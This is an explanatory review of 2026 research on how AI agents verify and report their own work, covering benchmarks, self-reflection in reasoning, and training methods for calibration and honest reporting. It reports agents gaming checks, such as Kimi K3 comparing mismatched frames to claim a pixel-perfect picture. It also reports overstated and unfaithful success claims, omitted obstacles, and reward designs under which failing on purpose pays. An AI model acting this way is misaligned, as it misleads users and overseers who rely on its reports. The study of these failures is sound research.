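Many agents run real tests on their work but test the wrong thing. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 51 tasks, each of which required installing a published research paper's software on a fresh computer. A hidden program then ran a short version of one of the paper's experiments. The best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed 51.0% of the tasks, and the weakest passed 7.8%. In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent chose to stop before reaching any time or step limit.

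AdaLoRA is a method for adapting a language model to a new task by training a small number of extra parameters. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the method's library, built a toy model, confirmed that the library worked on it and recorded the setup as a success. The hidden program ran the script used in the AdaLoRA paper to train a full-sized language model. The script crashed at once because it needed another package, which the toy test had not used.

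In 86 of the 102 cases, the agent had run some real part of the software before stopping. In the other 16, it had done only a shallower check, such as loading the library or printing a help message. Wang and colleagues classify most of the 102 as errors in judging whether the work was complete, including 32 in which the agent had marked its own setup as only partly working. Counting those 32 as errors seems harsh. Only one of the 33 runs that agents labelled "partial" passed, so the agents were nearly always right not to claim success. The 60 runs in which the agent claimed success but failed are clearer errors.

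### Explaining away a discrepancy

An agent may also find evidence of a mistake and dismiss it. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks that the model Kimi K3 had failed in the openJiuwen harness. Thirty-five of the runs ended with a final report, and in all 35 the agent claimed to have verified every requirement. In three of them, the agent had seen a discrepancy during its own checks but blamed it on a fault in its test program, a problem it had already fixed, or the way the original software behaved. Each time, the item it had dismissed failed the official tests.

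The same model changed a comparison so that its work would pass. The task was to design the circuits of a small game console so that the simulated picture matched a reference image pixel by pixel. The agent didn't have the image, so it wrote its own software model of the console and compared the circuits' output with that. Genuine repairs cut the mismatch more than a hundredfold. The agent then compared frame 60 from the software model with frame 40 from the circuits, found no differences and reported a pixel-perfect picture, but 123 of the 61,440 pixels were wrong. In another harness, the same model removed the remaining defect and passed.

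openJiuwen prompts the model to recheck all the requirements before it finishes, and it did so on 54 of the 63 Terminal-Bench tasks. The reminder didn't decide the outcome in any of the paired runs that Li and colleagues examined. On the console task, the agent spent seven more turns rechecking with the same faulty comparison and reached the same conclusion.

Agents did much better with clear error messages. Li and colleagues compared ten pairs of runs, each pair using the same model on the same task in two different harnesses, and found 192 signs of failure that an agent could have acted on. Agents usually responded by diagnosing or patching the problem, which worked in 116 of 133 cases. But when the decisive sign came from a test the agent had written itself, agents in the failed runs tended to dismiss or skip it.

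Sometimes the agent gets no sign that a command is stuck. One harness set no time limit on commands, and 34 runs ended with the agent waiting for a command that never finished. On an image-editing task, openJiuwen stopped a similar command after five minutes and told the model it had done so. The model then found the cause, saw that the command had already saved the finished image, and passed the task.

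### Claiming success without progress

An agent can also report success when it has achieved nothing. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated homes, where a model controls a robot and sees only what its camera shows. The tasks included finding an object, switching on an appliance and reporting whether something was open or closed. The simulator didn't tell the model whether an action had worked. The model had to end each task with a report, in which it could admit failure.

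Chen and colleagues looked closely at ten models. In 65–88% of the false reports of success, depending on the model, the robot had made no measurable progress, meaning it had moved no closer to its target and changed nothing that mattered to the task. GPT-5.4 ended 54% of its tasks with a false report of some kind, Claude Sonnet 4 ended 70%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ended 25%.

False reports of completion have at least two possible explanations. A model may misread the scene and think the task is done, or it may report completion to end the task when it is stuck. Chen and colleagues can't tell these apart from behaviour alone. To test whether better information would help, they told the models when an object was out of reach or the way was blocked. Gemini's share of tasks both completed and correctly reported rose by 13 points. Claude's false reports fell by 23 points, but its success rate rose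 by only 0.9 points, and it more often ran out of steps without reporting anything.

Some models had the opposite fault and wasted their work by failing to recognise that they had succeeded. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 of 1,000 tasks, but in 201 of those it carried on, mostly moving around, until it ran out of steps.

These results come from a deliberately sparse setting, and several of the models are old. An agent at a terminal gets error messages and can open the files it has written, so reporting success after doing nothing is much harder to excuse.

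### False finishes and running out of time

On the longest tasks, agents often don't get as far as a final check. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 tasks with a limit of about 90 minutes and gave partial credit for each stage. Time ran out in 79% of the failed runs, usually with most of the work undone. A better final check would not have made those runs succeed, and a slow one would have left less time for the work.

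The agents stopped by themselves in 124 failed runs. Only 14 of these were what the study calls false finishes, in which the agent had earned at least three quarters of the credit. Kimi K2.7 Code stopped at 92% on a database task, and seven models stopped on the same legal task with 80–87% of the credit and about 20 minutes left. But Kimi K2.6 had earned an average of only 11% when it stopped early, which looks more like giving up than misjudging a nearly finished job.

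### What the final report leaves out

If an agent can't confirm that its work is right, it can still tell the user that. The final report is the last chance to reveal missing support before someone relies on the result, and it is often the only part of the work anyone reads.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared agents' reports from real conversations with developers against records of what the agents had done. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or did not establish it. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one such claim, and 57 contained three or more. The sample comes from developers who had chosen to publish their logs, so the rate may differ in private companies.

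To see what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues separately analysed 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. Some fell into more than one group:

| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69% | An agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent its changes to the wrong place |
| Misreported observation | 13% | An agent kept only one line of a code checker's output and reported "All clean" |
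| Faulty explanation | 12% | An agent blamed one audio component for a silence that its tests had not traced to any component |
| Misattributed evidence | 8% | An agent reported a new version of a service as healthy, using a result from the old version |

Most of these reports contained real work and test results. In another case, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for its host program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging. The plugin hung on the next try. Yang and colleagues suggest reporting what the test covered and adding that nobody had yet checked startup in the real program, which would add only one sentence and claim no more than the agent had established.

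Checking a report against the record also seems easier than checking the work itself. When Yang and colleagues simply asked GPT-6 Astra to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them. When they had it go through the report claim by claim, guided by the known kinds of error, it found 87% and wrongly flagged only about 2% of the sound claims. A harness could run such a check before the user sees the report. The researchers warn that their labels may share some of the detector's mistakes, which would inflate its measured accuracy.

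A report can also mislead by omission, which a check of only its stated claims may miss. In OpenAI's November 2026 tests, for example, the GPT-6.2 models left some obstacles unmentioned. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to its Codex agent, so the models evidently had the information in many of these cases but didn't report it.

### Judging their own research

Research tasks are harder to check because there may be no test to run. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) had models try to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

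In November, Epoch AI followed this with *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which graded six recent models by hand on tasks from Epoch's own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and Astra 65%. On the research tasks, the models tended to stay with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference can lead a model reviewing its own draft to accept a poor first attempt that a human reviewer would send back.

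These tests cover one organisation's research work, and most jobs are not research. But they include some of the strongest public models of late 2026, while the terminal studies mostly used earlier models.

### Can an agent check against criteria it never received?

The agents in these studies can reasonably be defended, because the official tests were hidden and each agent had to guess what would count as finished. Li and colleagues note that none of their harnesses showed the agent the acceptance test, so every agent had to invent its own. In the long terminal tasks, the hidden tests also renamed data fields, added noise and rotated images. When seven models stop at nearly the same score on the same task, an unclear or hidden requirement is a likely cause.

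The defence is strongest for DeployBench. The agent's instructions were to run "a simple smoke test", such as a small demo, and not to run the paper's full experiments. GPT-5.3-Codex did roughly that with AdaLoRA, then failed a stricter, hidden test. But the agent also knew from the instructions that the user would run experiments on the machine later. The paper's training script was in the folder, and just starting it would have revealed the missing package. The agent couldn't have known which experiment the hidden test would run, but it could have chosen a check closer to what the user wanted.

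Hidden criteria probably also explain many of the errors that checks missed in the study by Luo and colleagues. They can't easily explain why agents left half of the exposed errors unrepaired, since the agents' own checks had already produced evidence of those errors. They also don't explain the robots that reported success before doing anything, because an instruction to switch on a lamp states what counts as success. Missing feedback from the simulator explains those false reports better, but only for some models.

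The defence is weakest for the final reports. Real users seldom supply a complete test, so an agent will sometimes be wrong about whether it has finished, but it can still describe its own actions accurately. The agent that reported "All clean" had itself filtered out the rest of the code checker's output. Kimi K3 never had the reference image for the game console, but its own record showed that it had compared two different frames.

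## Have models learned to check themselves, and can training improve it?

The terminal agents that Luo and colleagues tested checked nearly every first solution without being told to. Models that reason in writing similarly tend to stop, write something like "Wait, is that correct?" and go over a step again. Models learn both habits in training, but a model can learn to check its work without getting much better at finding its own mistakes.

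### Where "wait" comes from

The long written reasoning of current models owes much to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and programs with tests. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and a program compares each final answer with the answer key. Training then makes the text of the right solutions more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. In a simple version of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method, the size of the push depends on how a solution's reward $r_n$ compares with the average for its group:

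$$A_n = r_n - \bar{r}$$

If two of eight solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25, so training weights each right solution by 0.75 and each wrong one by −0.25.

When the reward depends only on the final answer, training reinforces or discourages every token in a solution equally. If a right solution contains "Wait, let me check that", training reinforces those words even if the check was pointless. It also discourages a useful check if the solution goes wrong later. The reward favours checking only if solutions with checks end in right answers more often than solutions without them.

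The developers of DeepSeek-R1 found that "wait" and similar words became several times more frequent during reinforcement learning, which led to reports of an "aha moment" in which the model learned to re-evaluate its work. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced "wait" through the training histories of open models and found that reinforcement learning rarely introduces it. In 18 training runs that started from models that did not use the word, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet in 17 of them "wait" stayed below one use per 20,000 tokens. One model's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, though it wrote "wait" only four times in 2.4 million tokens.

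Models usually pick up the word from training data. Of 14 models that lacked it, 13 began using it after fine-tuning (further training on examples) on written-out reasoning. In the open model OLMo-3, its frequency rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens during a middle stage of training whose data included such reasoning. Reinforcement learning then raised the frequency to about 12.7 per 1,000, but a different recipe applied to the same base model did not raise it severalfold.

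### Do the pauses catch errors?

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied what reasoning models do after reaching an answer. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight models and had a language model mark each place where a solution stated an answer. They counted the text between one stated answer and the next as a reflection. More than 90% of reflections kept the existing answer, whether it was right or wrong. The share that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly under 2%.

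The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, the opposite of what a good monitor would do.

The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is, because a reflection that follows a right answer has nothing to correct. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its output became 30% shorter, but its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. The text after the first answer therefore removed about a fifth of the errors, although the stopping program may have cut some solutions off too early. The study also leaves out checks that a model makes before its first answer, which might catch mistakes in early steps.

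Many of the pauses models take to check their work are largely unnecessary. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, found that models often wrote "wait" without giving it a high probability when the reflection that followed only confirmed earlier work. When they blocked the word wherever its probability was low, five models wrote 8–19% less with nearly the same accuracy.

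Kou and colleagues tested more directly whether the words respond to mistakes. They wrote two versions of the start of a solution, identical except for one arithmetic error, and had the model continue from each. They then recorded whether "wait", "hmm", "actually" or a similar marker appeared within two sentences. Their measure of sensitivity comes from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(\text{detection rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

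The function $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so $d'$ is 0 if the markers appear equally often with and without an error. For OLMo-3, $d'$ rose from 0.57 to 1.09 during reinforcement learning, and a measure of how readily the markers appear at all also rose. The rates in the first two rows below are derived from these two measures. Kou and colleagues report the rates for "wait" alone.

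| How often the marker appears | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any marker, after an error | 57% | 78% |
| Any marker, after sound steps | 35% | 38% |
| "Wait", after an error | 47% | 74% |
| "Wait", after sound steps | 20% | 25% |

The model's use of "wait" is evidence of an error, and stronger evidence after training. This is compatible with the finding that most reflections change nothing. If one step in ten is wrong, the rates in the table imply that after training, 24% of the model's uses of "wait" would follow an error, compared with 21% before. The rest would follow sound steps, because those are much more common.

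The evidence for this result is limited to one training run of a model with 7 billion parameters and to planted arithmetic errors. When reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning on reasoning examples, as it does in many released models, sensitivity changed much less, from 0.82 to 1.02 in one model and from 0.97 to 0.86 in a larger one. A marker also shows only that the model reacted, and the model may still fail to repair the step.

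Repair was the weak point when *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested eight models on an open-ended task. The models had to supply questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses puzzles with an obvious but wrong answer, without copying existing test items. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, though many people answer 10. For each failed question, the model explained the failure, wrote itself advice and tried again.

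The average share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. But when a second attempt failed, it repeated the same kind of fault 85.4% of the time. Chance alone would have produced 74.7%, because a few kinds of fault were so common, so the excess is real but modest. A plain retry without advice did about as well as two of the three kinds of advice. In one case, o4-mini chose a famous riddle about lily pads and reasoned, wrongly, that it was not part of the test. After reflecting, it submitted the same riddle with the same justification.

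Newer models have replaced all those tested in the studies by Kang, Weatherhead and their colleagues and in the experiment on suppressing "wait", so the rates measured in this research are a poor guide to today's leading models.

### Better first answers instead of better checks

Kang and colleagues also studied what models learn from examples that contain more reflection. They took correct solutions that stated the right answer more than six times and made six versions of the training set, cutting the solutions after the first stated answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They fine-tuned two small models on each version, using 28 million tokens each time.

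Models trained on the six-answer version scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the one-answer version. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for 0.3, even though the models wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per problem. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra text showed the models more ways to solve each problem, which taught them mathematics but not how to catch their own mistakes.

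Adding examples of successful correction to the training set did not help either. Llama 3.1 8B followed a wrong answer with a right one 5.0% of the time when trained on no such examples, and 5.3% when every example contained a correction. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 4.1% to 3.6%. In two further models, reinforcement learning improved first answers by 7.7 and 4.6 points but increased the contribution of reflection by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

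Rewarding the final answer gives a model little reason to correct itself, since a good first answer earns the full reward without any correction. SCoRe, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, had the model answer each question twice, with its first answer in view the second time, and gave it a bonus if the second answer was better. If the bonus is large enough, a model can earn more reward by getting its first answer wrong on purpose, so the trainer also has to protect the quality of first answers.

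### Learning repair from a stronger model

Luo and colleagues then trained three of their weaker terminal agents. The usual approach is to train a weaker student model to imitate a strong teacher model completing whole tasks. But these examples show only how to check the teacher's solutions, which contain different mistakes from the student's.

In their method, the student works on a task until it has a complete solution. The teacher, GLM-5.2, then takes over in the same terminal with an instruction to check the solution, fix any defect and check again. The researchers keep the run only if the result passes the task's tests. They then delete the instruction and train the student to imitate only the teacher's part, with the student's own part kept as context. If the student's solution was already right, the example shows how to check it and stop.

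Each student trained on about 7,500 examples. The comparison with ordinary imitation used the same tasks and the same number of examples:

| Student | Test | Before training | Imitating whole runs | Imitating the takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | TerminalBench 2.1 | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | TerminalBench 2.1 | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | TerminalBench 2.1 | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
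| Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | SWE-bench Verified | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

The gains on TerminalBench are 9.7, 16.9 and 11.6 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a different kind of test in which the agent repairs faults in existing software, imitating whole runs lowered all three models' scores, by up to 26 points. The takeover method lowered the smallest model's score only slightly and raised the other two.

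Not all of the gain comes from checking. On average, first solutions improved by 5.5 points, and the work after the first solution added 7.2 points more than it had before training. The first improvement is surprising because the students never trained on producing first solutions. Better checks and better repairs could both have contributed to the second. Luo and colleagues also varied who wrote the solution that the teacher took over. The 9B model reached 33.3% when it had written the solutions itself and 29.2% when the teacher had written them. With 89 tasks and three runs each, that difference is only suggestive.

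The trained students took 12–36% fewer turns on tasks that every version could solve, but wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as many tokens. The method's main limit is its need for a better teacher. The best student reached 63.3%, well below GLM-5.2's 78.7%, and the developers of the strongest models have no stronger model to take over.

### Rewarding a search for what it adds

An agent that gathers its own data also has to learn when to look for more. A reward for the right answer is an imprecise signal for this, because the agent may guess correctly without searching, or find the right page and misread it. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (Sun, Wu and Mao, 2026) adds a reward for each decision to search or carry on.

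Their agent answers a question in steps, and each step ends in an intermediate conclusion, such as the name of a song's performer. To score a search, they remove the conclusion and have the model write replacements under two conditions, with the retrieved passages and without them. They measure the uncertainty $U$ of each replacement from its token probabilities. A curve $f$ converts the average uncertainty into an estimated chance of being right. They fitted it beforehand to 50,000 steps from training questions, with 32 conclusions per step. The scores are

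$$S_{\text{search}} = f(\bar{U}_{\text{with}}) - f(\bar{U}_{\text{without}}) \qquad S_{\text{no search}} = f(\bar{U}) - b$$

Here $b$ is a fixed reference level, the estimated reliability at the average uncertainty in the calibration data. If the passages raise the estimate from 40% to 85%, the reward for the search is 0.45. If they raise it from 90% to 91%, the reward is 0.01. The average over all the steps is added to the usual reward for a correct final answer.

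A Qwen2.5-7B model trained this way averaged 69.3% across seven question-answering benchmarks, against 67.2% for the best earlier method, HiPRAG, and made 6.8% fewer searches. It searched 21% less on questions that need one fact and 7% more on questions that need several. When asked for the father of the performer of *Je dis aime*, the trained model searched once for the performer, Matthieu Chedid, and again for his father. The HiPRAG model searched once and named the father of a different singer from the results as Chedid's.

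On a smaller model, the extra reward raised the score from 61.2% to 65.9%. When the researchers used raw token probabilities instead of the fitted curve, the score rose only to 61.9%.

The weakness of the reliability estimate is that it measures how predictable a conclusion is to the model, and a predictable conclusion can still be unsupported. In the return-rate example, an agent that has averaged April and May would probably write "5.1%" with high confidence, so it could earn a positive score for carrying on without June. A model could also raise its scores by becoming more certain about everything, because the curve stays fixed while the model changes. Sun and colleagues checked the trained model with a separate judge and found that higher estimates still went with more accurate conclusions, and larger rises in the estimate with larger gains in accuracy. This is reassuring for factual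 questions with Wikipedia as the source, but it doesn't cover an agent that has to notice it hasn't opened a file.

### What a model learns when it predicts its own accuracy

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied monitoring alone. They trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to choose the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from different topics than the training questions.

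The training worked by the usual measure, correlation with accuracy. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04. Afterwards, a score read from their internal activity had a correlation of 0.73. The two figures are hard to compare exactly because the method changed, but the improvement held for every model and dataset.

Yax and colleagues then looked at what the score was following. Besides accuracy, they computed each model's consistency, which is high when the model puts nearly all its probability on one option. For $M$ options with an entropy of $H$,

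$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

Confidence followed accuracy on questions close to the training data, such as new kinds of arithmetic for a model trained on arithmetic, but followed consistency on more distant questions. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on medical questions and tested on new medical topics, its confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. In models where arithmetic training had made confidence follow accuracy on arithmetic, confidence went back to following consistency on science and medicine.

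The two measures usually agree, because a competent model that is consistent is mostly right. They come apart when a model firmly believes something false. Suppose it gives 97% probability to one of four options and 1% to each of the others:

| The favoured option is | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Wrong | 0.01 | 0.88 |

A confidence score that follows consistency is the same in both rows, so no threshold can send back the second answer and keep the first. Yax and colleagues saw this in their data, where the medical model gave high confidence to many questions that it almost always got wrong. Repeated sampling has the same problem when all ten runs answer West, but the models in Yax and colleagues' study had been trained specifically to predict their mistakes.

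On questions similar to its training data, the model can do better because it has learned which topics it tends to get wrong, as an outside observer could. A company could use this by training a confidence score on the kind of question its agent will face. The experiment used small models that answered immediately, without reasoning or tools, so larger models that work through a problem may have more evidence for judging their answers.

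### Rewards for honest confidence

The reward for a correct answer can also include a term for stated confidence. RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), a method from Damani and colleagues at MIT, uses

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the confidence that the model states. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out as

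$$E[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The model's average reward is highest, at $p^2$, when its stated confidence $q$ equals its probability $p$ of being right, so becoming more accurate also raises its reward. A model that is right 30% of the time averages 0.09 if it states 30% confidence and −0.27 if it states 90%.

The form of the calibration penalty determines whether a model can earn more by failing on purpose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains how this can happen with another standard penalty, the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. With that penalty, the same honest model earns about −0.31 on average, while a model that gives a deliberately wrong answer and states zero confidence earns 0. The second model would be perfectly calibrated but useless. With the squared penalty, the honest attempt earns more, because it gets 0.09 while the deliberate failure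 still gets 0.

Other problems remain in practice. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that giving more weight to the squared penalty created a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models exploited confidence rewards on practical datasets. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the reward to confidence the model states while reasoning, which could help a harness intervene before the final answer.

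### Rewards for giving up

An agent still needs a rule for acting on its confidence score. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) train models to decide when to attempt a task and when to fall back. The reward is 1 for a success, 0 for an error, and an amount $c$ in between for a safe fallback, such as saying "I don't know" or restoring a database. If $c = 0.8$, an attempt has a higher expected reward than the fallback only when its chance of success is above 80%. Under the usual reward, $c$ is 0, so guessing is better than falling back whenever the guess has any chance of success.

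In a simple maze task, ordinary methods learned to fall back every time. Once a model almost always gives up, it hardly ever samples a success, so training has almost nothing to reinforce. Arora and colleagues therefore maximise

$$(1-c)\log P(\text{success}) + c\,\log\bigl(1 - P(\text{error})\bigr)$$

The first logarithm falls without limit as success becomes impossible, which keeps pushing the model to try.

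On AIME competition problems, the most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by 3.1 percentage points. Assuming the model had previously attempted every problem, about two thirds of the answers it still gave were right, up from about a fifth. That is a large improvement for a user who has to act on the answers, but the model also declined nearly three quarters of the problems.

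The training needs an answer key but no labels marking which problems are too hard. The model may be learning to recognise the types of problem it usually fails, in which case it would still miss errors on questions that look easy.

### Admitting failure

Rewarding a model for success doesn't directly affect what it tells the user after it fails. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model that reported its failures, then trained it to combine four numbers into a target, rewarding only correct solutions. They repeated the training 20 times with different random seeds.

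Across 20 runs, the trained models solved between 34% and 49% of the problems, but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. They falsely claimed success in 9% to 28% of failures. Even when the only change was how the same calculations were split into batches, which affects only the rounding of numbers, the admission rate ranged from 19% to 85%.

On average, admissions fell only from 68% to 63%, and half of the runs ended above the starting point. So the behaviour drifted because the reward did not depend on it, not because training systematically taught the model to hide its failures. The polite phrase "Thanks for the question" drifted in the same way, appearing in anywhere from 0 to 90% of responses when nothing determined its use. Its frequency stayed almost perfectly stable when a marker in the prompt determined when to use it.

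Feng and colleagues made the admissions more consistent by penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed attempts. With the penalty, the smallest models solved a smaller share of problems and a larger model solved slightly more. A developer who tests one trained model for honest reporting can't assume that another trained the same way will report as honestly.

A more direct approach is to reward the admission separately. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained models to write a confession after the main answer and rewarded them for its honesty, regardless of how well they did the task. The confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour. But a model can confess only what its record or internal state reveals, so a confident error may go unmentioned here too.

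### Learning to look careful

Training can teach a model to appear to check its work when that is easier to learn than actually checking it. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on only 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait". The model then wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens and solved 41.0% of MATH-500. Reinforcement learning later eliminated the word while raising accuracy to 77.6%, so this model could drop it without doing worse.

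If the reward comes from a language model's opinion, training could preserve such pauses. Kou and colleagues had experts label 60 sentences from OLMo-3, and estimated from those labels that the share of real revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% over training. One automatic judge's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, because it had counted many sentences from the earlier model as revisions when they revised nothing. A developer who used that judge to reward revision would have encouraged more sentences of that kind.

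Training a model to judge solutions has a similar problem. If 90% of the solutions are right, a model that approves everything gets 90% of the reward. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes precautions against this, including an emphasis on hard cases. It reports that practice in judging its own work then helped the model learn to solve problems faster. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained models only to verify. They solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, with much shorter reasoning and fewer "fake" checks. This suggests that practice in judging can reduce empty checking, as long as the judgements are scored against an answer key.

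The more reliable tests change something and check whether the model reacts, as Kou and colleagues did by planting an arithmetic error. A trainer could apply this method to missing data by removing a necessary file from half of the tasks. The trainer would reward the agent for searching or declining when the file is absent, and for answering when it is present. Writing "I have verified all three months" would earn no reward in either case.
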